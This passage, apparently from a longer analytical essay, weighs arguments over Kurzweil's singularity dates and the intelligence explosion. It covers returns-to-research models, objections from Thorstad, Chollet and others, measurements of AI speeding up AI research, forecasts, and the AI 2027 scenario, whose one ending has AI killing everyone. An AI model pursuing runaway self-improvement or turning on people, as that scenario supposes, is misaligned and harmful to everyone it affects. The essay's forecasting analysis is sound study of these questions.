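Allen and Greaves's mistake doesn't make Kurzweil right. He too was largely wrong about where the missing software would come from, because he had counted on brain research to supply much of it. Recent progress makes both human-level AI by 2029 and superhuman AI by 2045 more likely. But Kurzweil's scenario also requires people to merge with machines by 2045, and an AI's success in mathematics, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is little evidence that surgeons will be able to connect a neocortex to the cloud.

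## Objections to the feedback loop itself

The idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't include a date, so an objection to it has to explain why the feedback loop would fail even once AI can improve AI. Smarter AI might be no better at AI research. Progress might depend on something intelligence can't speed up, such as the months it takes to train a new model. Or each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that smarter researchers can't keep up. Allen's complexity brake would count against an intelligence explosion only if discoveries got harder for machines faster than the machines improved.

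### The arithmetic of the loop

Much of the dispute is about the returns to research, or r. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency is how much a program can do with a given amount of computing, so when it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of computers stays fixed. The amount of research per month is then proportional to efficiency. For efficiency to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive as they were during the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives the length of each doubling as a multiple of the one before:

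2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the loop develops like this:

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 27 years | about 7 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 3 years | about 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | about 20 months | about 8 days |

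When r is 1, the extra productivity offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is a steady exponential. When r is 0.7, the extra difficulty outweighs the extra productivity, and progress slows. When r is 2, the doubling times are 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 20.5 months. Efficiency would in theory be infinite by then, though in practice some limit would stop the growth first.

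An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress. If switching from human to AI researchers made the first doubling ten times shorter, ten doublings would take under three years even with r at 0.7. Some people would call that an intelligence explosion, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

### From AI to ever better AI

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives Good's argument a more careful form. He uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

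Chalmers expects the step from AI to AI+ because people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, just as programmers can improve almost any program. Brain emulation might be an exception, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. But he thinks emulations would help researchers find an extendible method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle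 within the loop.

Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion but doubted schedules like Kurzweil's. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because nobody had come close to finding the right software, and he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. His argument allows centuries for it to arrive, so a reader could accept every criticism of Kurzweil's dates and still find the argument as strong as before.

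Chalmers also answers those who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. He argues that the loop needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Whether other abilities would also improve is a separate question, since better programming might bring better science without bringing much wisdom.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

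In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects that an explosion requires rapid growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often stops early. He cites a 1960 model, based on the accelerating growth of world population, in which the population became infinite in 2026.

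Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These objections weaken Chalmers's support for the thesis but don't show that it is false.

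Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

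He is probably right about that, but falling productivity stops the loop only if ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Although each discovery took much more work than the one before, each doubling would have taken only 0.57 times as long as the last if better chips had increased research effort in proportion. Chip research also needs expensive equipment, so extra thinking alone would have sped up progress by less than this.

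Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for X. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In the model with r, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. A bottleneck would break that link, which could stop the loop from running away even if r were high. It would still permit a large increase in speed, since research at ten times the old pace would make a decade of progress in a year.

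Thorstad adds that growth must eventually meet physical limits, citing transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. As with Modis's S-curves, the strength of this objection depends on how far away those limits are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence.

Thorstad's last argument is about what intelligence means. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say they did.

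Part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo rating used in chess is a logarithm of playing strength. Steady gains in Elo mean that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so the same progress could accurately be called linear or exponential. Chalmers had noticed a similar difficulty with his own argument, which can work on one measure of intelligence but fail when that measure is rescaled.

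The model with r avoids the problem by measuring efficiency. But as Ord says, it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, and a vast number of AI researchers might still be poor at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion need to say which abilities will grow and why those abilities would let machines transform the world.

### Difficulty, environment and civilization

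The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, doubling intelligence takes four times as much total work, which corresponds to an r of 0.5 in the model. If a mind also works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year.

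If the work of designing a mind were proportional to its intelligence, growth would be exponential, and if the work rose more slowly than that, progress would accelerate. Naam's argument is therefore an objection to an intelligence explosion itself, and it doesn't depend on when AI arrives. But it assumes a particular rate at which difficulty rises, and nobody has designed a series of increasingly intelligent minds from which to measure that rate.

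Naam also compared companies such as Intel to superhuman intelligences. Intel has employed thousands of engineers, given them powerful computers and used the results to design better computers, without causing an intelligence explosion. This is evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades and produce only steady growth. However, in Good's loop the researchers themselves become more intelligent, whereas better chips didn't do this for Intel's engineers, who did most of the difficult thinking.

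François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems and a particular environment, so a brain can't become vastly more capable by itself. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from civilization, including language, books and tools. Civilization already improves itself, since scientists build on earlier discoveries, yet in his view science advances at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in the resources it consumes.

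Yudkowsky replied that a mind doesn't have to be good at every imaginable problem to be generally intelligent. The real world is full of regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them can learn many different subjects. People share most of their biology with chimpanzees but can do things that chimpanzees can't do at all. The history of science shows what happens when tools improve while brains stay nearly the same, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if brains improved as well.

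Chollet and Yudkowsky both have a point. Chollet is right that intelligence needs something to work on, but an AI may not need to wait for civilization to provide it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Language models start with much of what civilization has written down. AI research is harder to practice than Go, though, because testing an idea can require a long and costly experiment. Chollet's objection is most convincing as a claim about such bottlenecks, which Yudkowsky's reply doesn't rule out.

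### Current estimates of r

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the high end, 0.6 times as long. They conclude that if AI did all the research on AI software, there is about an even chance that progress would accelerate.

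Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how this can overestimate r. Some new techniques help large models much more than small ones, and companies have been training larger models every year. Part of the apparent gain in software therefore comes from the extra computing power. A feedback loop running on a fixed stock of computers wouldn't get that part of the gain.

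In one of his examples, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 techniques would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new techniques look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new techniques to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations, and the old techniques could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the new ones would be only 2.5 times as efficient at that size.

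Measured in doublings, the gain has shrunk by about a quarter. Reducing an r of 1.2 by a quarter would bring it to about 0.9, and the loop would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computing doesn't grow much in that time. He wants them to publish the data that would settle how large the correction should be. Even a modest correction could change whether the loop accelerates, because the central estimate of r is so close to 1.

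Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, say the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. Current evidence about r doesn't support confidence that an intelligence explosion will happen, or that it won't.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before it is trained to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lower is better, and the loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This trend alone isn't enough to estimate r, because extra computing and better algorithms can both lower the loss. If better algorithms caused most of the fall, a software feedback loop would be more plausible, and AI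 could keep improving for some time after chips stopped improving.

AI researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Suppose that, without more computers for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 1.41. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, so each would take 1.26 times as long as the one before. The loop would slow down even though r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 1.2 counts only thinking as an input, so it may already allow for part of this effect.

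### How much AI research AI can do

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. These figures are for tasks with clear instructions. The METR staff tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and were confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause.

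The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmark scores, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers can't check that evidence.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason. One good idea may have been enough to cause that acceleration. METR's comparison starts from about the same date, so the doubling at Anthropic comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

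People's impressions of their own speed are a poor substitute for measurements like these. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which researchers report how much AI helps them.

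Whether AI can do the creative part of research is a separate question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. A second model, with different supporting software, failed in the same way.

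These failures are compatible with a doubling in speed at Anthropic. If engineering took half of a research team's time and AI made it instantaneous, the team would work twice as fast while people still chose all the questions. The remaining human work would then be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, and faster engineering could not speed the team up any further. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR they saw early signs that AI might soon contribute to the most important parts of training by itself.

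Two case studies are a small sample, and models are improving quickly. AI has already done original research in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but it is much harder to check whether an idea about AI is promising. If that difficulty persists, it counts against an intelligence explosion in general, because the loop needs AI that can choose good research questions as well as carry out experiments. If the next few models overcome it, the failures of 2026 will be evidence only about when the loop starts.

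Better measurements are on the way. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers track how much of their research AI performs. A rising share would show that companies are closer to automating research, but it wouldn't show that r is above 1, because each improvement could still take longer than the last even if AI did all the research.

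### Three feedback loops

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Davidson and colleagues describe two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, they call the result a software explosion. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs more factories too. Their rough estimates are:

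| Type of explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Producing enough new chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Building chip factories (years) | 90% | 10²³ times |

Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. The chances assume that AI and robots have taken over all the relevant work and that people don't interfere, for instance through regulation or war. The overall chances of an explosion would therefore have to be lower.

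An objection to the software loop may not apply to the other loops. Suppose a reader who accepts these estimates learns that the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. If the software loop could accelerate by itself, the three loops together would accelerate too. Acceleration by software alone is therefore a special case of acceleration by all three, just as Kurzweil's scenario is a special case of superhuman AI, and the same formula applies. The chance that all three together accelerate falls from 90 percent to (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 80 percent.

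The objection that computers for experiments would be scarce is of this limited kind, because more chip factories would relieve the shortage. The objection that AI can't do original research is much broader. Without original research, AI couldn't keep improving software or chip designs, and the factory loop could only produce more chips of the same kind.

The type of explosion also affects how quickly AI would improve. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress on its own, and the full-stack loop begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. It becomes extremely fast only after robots have built many factories. Whether that counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the definition requires progress to be. A critic who shows that AI won't become superhuman within weeks of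 automating research has refuted a sudden explosion, but not this slower one.

### Why a vertical curve is hard to get

In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability goes to infinity on a particular date. Ord describes one by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In it, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only four years in total.

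Ord shows that a vertical curve of this kind depends on how long each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Improvement comes in steps, because someone has to train or build each new system before it can help with the next one. For capability to become infinite by some date, infinitely many steps have to fit in before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to 2 years. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they never produce a vertical curve.

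Larger improvements can't make up for a generation time that stops shrinking. If training a model always takes three months, there are only four steps in a year. Even if each step made AI ten times as capable, the total gain would be 10,000 times, which is still finite. The model with r leaves out this limit because it treats improvement as continuous. With r at 2, efficiency doubles in eight days by the tenth doubling. A company that needed three months to train each model could match that average pace only if each new model brought several doublings' worth of progress.

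Ord thinks the time between AI generations probably can't fall anywhere near zero. He considers it quite plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over research, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. This counts strongly against a literal singularity, in which capability becomes infinite, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that. It counts only weakly against an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to become far more capable quickly. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold increase in speed could be dangerous.

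His analysis also limits what anyone can conclude from early data. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, progress would be faster than exponential. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would never become vertical. A few years of measurements can't prove that a loop will run away or that it will fizzle, because returns can change later. This supports Thorstad's complaint about relying on Turing, but the same limit applies to a skeptic who finds that r is slightly below 1 in 2026.

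### If Kurzweil is right and the loop fails

Kurzweil could be right about both 2029 and 2045 without an intelligence explosion. Suppose r is 0.7, so that AI improving its own software would slow down without other help. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 2.7 times as much research effort as the one before, but only doubles the effort available. If people also increase the number of computers used for AI research by 35 percent during each doubling, the available effort grows by a factor of 2.7 (2 × 1.35), and the doubling time stays the same.

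AI would then improve along a smooth exponential, much as Kurzweil predicts. If its efficiency doubled about every nine and a half months, human-level AI in 2029 would become about a million times more efficient by 2045. If surgeons had also learned to connect people's brains to it, his scenario (K) would be true. AI would be doing the research, but the loop alone would not sustain this pace. If people stopped adding computers, each doubling would take longer than the last. A proof in 2026 that all this would happen would therefore refute X and confirm Kurzweil's timeline.

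## What changes when a predicted date slips or passes

Neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived, so he hasn't missed one yet. Critics can still argue that a date is too precise, too early or too late. Only the argument that it is too early can count against superhuman AI (S).

AI Impacts criticizes the 2045 date as too precise. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and puts all of it on 2045. If AI Impacts persuades them that nothing singles out that year, they might spread the same 60 percent evenly over 2027 to 2065. They would then be much less sure when superhuman AI will arrive, but would still give it a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2100.

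If another critic shows that everything will take twenty years longer, the range moves to 2047–2085. The chance of superhuman AI by 2065 falls to about 29 percent, while the chance by 2100 stays at 60 percent. A delay makes S less likely only if it moves some of the probability past the deadline.

Evidence that 2045 is too late a prediction counts in favor of an intelligence explosion. If superhuman AI looks likely in the early 2030s, wars, laws and shortages have less time to prevent it. Someone who says Kurzweil is wrong about 2045 may mean that the singularity will come sooner.

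### Current forecasts

Several recent forecasts put superhuman AI well before 2045. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, was that the first general AI would arrive in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters expected a weaker kind of general AI in September 2027, and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after that. Adding those two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI itself, so the forecasts are not fully consistent. This may be because far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

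In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, earlier than they forecast in August, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. S requires more, since such an AI could still be poor at other kinds of work. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, but a forecast that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong.

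Other experts expect a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from that April and May. It defined general AI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' forecasts give a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80 percent gives overall chances of very roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent, respectively.

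Those dates may already be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In May, before the survey had closed, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected AI to improve more slowly. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and people who underestimate the next model may not be predicting superhuman AI too late.

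Kurzweil's 2029 is therefore slightly earlier than the Metaculus median and about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's. His 2045 is harder to compare because it is his date for people to finish merging with machines. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 4.5 percent chance that anyone would upload a human mind within five years of general AI. Uploading differs from connecting a neocortex to the cloud, but the figure suggests they don't expect AI to transform the brain quickly. The AI in Kurzweil's scenario could arrive roughly on time and the merger decades late, which would make S true and K false.

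### Waiting for something that may never come

Suppose that at the start of 2006, just after Kurzweil's book came out, someone gave superhuman AI a 40 percent chance of never arriving and spread the other 60 percent evenly over the years 2006 to 2065. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, superhuman AI would arrive in 2006 in one, in 2007 in another, and so on through 2065, and it would never arrive in the remaining forty futures.

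If a critic convinces this person only that superhuman AI won't arrive in the 2040s, that rules out ten of the 100 futures. It still arrives by 2065 in 50 of the remaining 90, or about 56 percent. Reaching the end of 2045 without it would lower that chance much more, because it would rule out forty futures. Superhuman AI would then arrive by 2065 in only 20 of the remaining 60, or 33 percent. But it would arrive within the next ten years in ten of those 60, so the chance for the coming decade would be about 17 percent, up from 10 percent in 2006.

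Many people find it strange that one of these chances rises while the other falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, call them the short-term and long-term "hope functions". One of their examples has the same numbers as the one above. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night in a city where 60 percent of routes still run that late. If the bus is running, it will come by midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. Each interval corresponds to a decade in the AI example:

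| Time at the bus stop | Date in the AI example | Chance that it comes at all | Chance that it comes in the next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Start of 2006 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | End of 2015 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:40 | End of 2025 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 11:45 | End of 2035 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:50 | End of 2045 | 33% | 17% |
| 11:55 | End of 2055 | 20% | 20% |

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and an equivalent one about searching a desk for a letter. The students judged the long-term chance in one problem and the short-term chance in the other. Only 12 students correctly judged which way both chances move, and nobody who gave numbers got all three right.

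About two-thirds of the answers held one of the chances fixed. Some students gave the bus a 60 percent chance of coming however long the tourist waited. Others subtracted 10 points for every interval, which gives 50, 30 and 10 percent at 11:35, 11:45 and 11:55. The right answers are 56, 43 and 20 percent. In the AI example, the first mistake would leave S at 60 percent at the end of 2045, despite forty years of waiting. The second would cut it to 20 percent, which is too low.

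All the students had taken introductory statistics, where they had learned that past coin flips don't affect the next one. Falk and colleagues think they applied that lesson too widely, treating the probability as a fixed property of the desk or the bus system. One student wrote that the chance was "80%, and that's it!" Another group did better with a desk that had two locked drawers out of ten, because they could see that the locked drawers made up a growing share of the places left. Eighteen of 54 got that version right. None of them then solved the bus problem, so people can follow the reasoning in one setting and miss it in another.

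Quiggin subtitled his October 2026 post "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", after the joke that fusion power is always twenty years in the future. Kurzweil's dates haven't kept slipping in this way, since 2045 was forty years away when he published it and is now nineteen years away.

Even a forecaster who keeps postponing a date may be reasoning well. In the example, the midpoint of the years still available moves from 2035 to 2055 by the end of 2045. The forecaster's confidence should also fall, from 60 to 33 percent. Someone who moves the date and stays just as sure resembles Sherlock Holmes in one of Falk and colleagues' examples. Holmes is sure that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts, and as the busts are broken, each empty one makes him more hopeful about the next. His growing hope is correct only because he was certain from the start, and few people can justify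 being certain about superhuman AI.

### Fifty-six years without AI

The chance for the next decade rises in the bus example because the bus will come by midnight or not at all. Superhuman AI has no such deadline, and the range ending in 2065 was only an assumption. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk man trying keys in the dark, who may have the wrong bunch and can't keep track of which keys he has tried. Each failure lowers both the chance that his next try will work and the chance that he will ever succeed.

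Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter uses a model closer to the drunk man's situation. Each year, somebody tosses a coin that decides whether human-level AI arrives that year, but we don't know how the coin is weighted. They start counting at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field of research, so by 2012 there had been 56 tosses without AI. How surprising that is depends on the coin:

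| Chance of AI each year | Chance of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10⁵⁶ |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

Fifty-six years without AI are about 200 times more likely if the yearly chance of success is 1 percent than if it is 10 percent, so the long wait counts heavily against 10 percent. But the wait is less than twice as likely at 0.0001 percent as at 1 percent, so it hardly helps decide whether AI should take about a century or about a million years.

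Someone in 1956 who thought yearly chances of 10, 1 and 0.01 percent equally plausible would have given AI about a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years. By 2012, with AI still not developed, they would have nearly ruled out the 10 percent yearly chance, and their estimate for the next ten years would have fallen to about 4 percent.

The starting year matters too. If serious work on general AI only began with the first conference on the subject in 2008, just four years of work had passed by 2012. Even if the chance of success were 10 percent each year, four years would pass without AI about two times in three, so the wait would be weak evidence against that estimate.

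Above all, the model leaves out visible progress. A coin looks the same one toss before it lands on "AI" as it did fifty tosses earlier. The model would count the years since 2012 as more failures, so someone relying on it alone would now give AI a lower chance of arriving within ten years than they did in 2012. Yet in those years AI learned to write software and do original research in mathematics. When we can see progress directly, we don't need to estimate the odds from the length of the wait. The model also treats every year alike, although far more people and money go into AI now than in 1956. Muehlhauser and Salamon knew it was simplistic and suggested it only as a starting point, to revise as other evidence came in.

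Forecasters can measure progress against a schedule before its final date arrives. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. Evidence about progress will also matter in 2045. If AI is just short of superhuman by then and still improving, 33 percent will be too low for the person in the example. If it has hardly improved since 2030, 33 percent will probably be too high.

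### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The deadline for Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours on each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

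AI has already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time, then picked which was the person. After five minutes, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when it hadn't. The researchers also ran a 15-minute version, but two hours with a determined judge is much harder. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet itself, and in October 2025 they gave an AI an 85 percent chance of passing in time.

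A win for Kurzweil would support the part of K about human-level AI by 2029, but it wouldn't settle whether the exponential trends continue or whether people merge with machines by 2045. It might not even show that AI had reached human level at everything else. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, says the Turing test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, and that the models did well partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

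If Kapor wins, the effect on S will depend on why the computer failed. Judges might recognize it by its writing style, which has little to do with whether AI can do science or run a company. If it forgot what it had said an hour earlier, that would count more against S, because nearly all intellectual work requires a good memory.

The end of 2045 will settle the rest of K, along with Allen and Greaves's claim that no route to superhuman AI succeeds by then. An intelligence explosion (X) isn't tied to a date. The real test of X is how fast AI improves once it can do nearly all AI research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there could be good evidence about X before the bet with Kapor ends. If AI can't do that research until 2060, both of Kurzweil's dates will have passed without testing X.

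## The same dispute over the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has drawn much the same criticism as Kurzweil's timeline, over a date that was less than three years away when it came out. It describes month by month how AI could take over the coding of new AI systems in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that he and his colleagues expected AI agents to improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. Thescenario has two endings, one in which people slow AI development down and another in which companies race ahead and AI kills everyone.

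The AI 2027 scenario doesn't need brain implants or a law covering all technology, so many complaints about Kurzweil don't apply to it. However, it clearly includes an intelligence explosion (X), which Kurzweil's scenario may not. If a reader gives X a 30 percent chance and the AI 2027 scenario a 10 percent chance, learning only that the scenario is false lowers the chance of X to 20/90, or about 22 percent. The failure of an equally unlikely scenario without an explosion could not lower the chance of X as much.

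### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5 percent chance of reaching some level in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 percent. This forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it won't happen in 2027.

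According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 when the scenario came out. The median for Eli Lifland, another of the writers, was 2031. The group says that it was never confident in the 2027 date, and that it still believes, as it did in April 2025, that people will eventually build superintelligence, might do so soon, and should prepare for that.

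### A curve that reaches infinity

The longest criticism of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. It examines only the model that estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, which underlies the first part of the story. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

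One version of the model extrapolates METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts in 2025, when AI succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take a person ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who developed the model with him, put the threshold at a month and a half. Each gave about a 40 percent chance that task length would grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time, and about a 40 percent chance that it would grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

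With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

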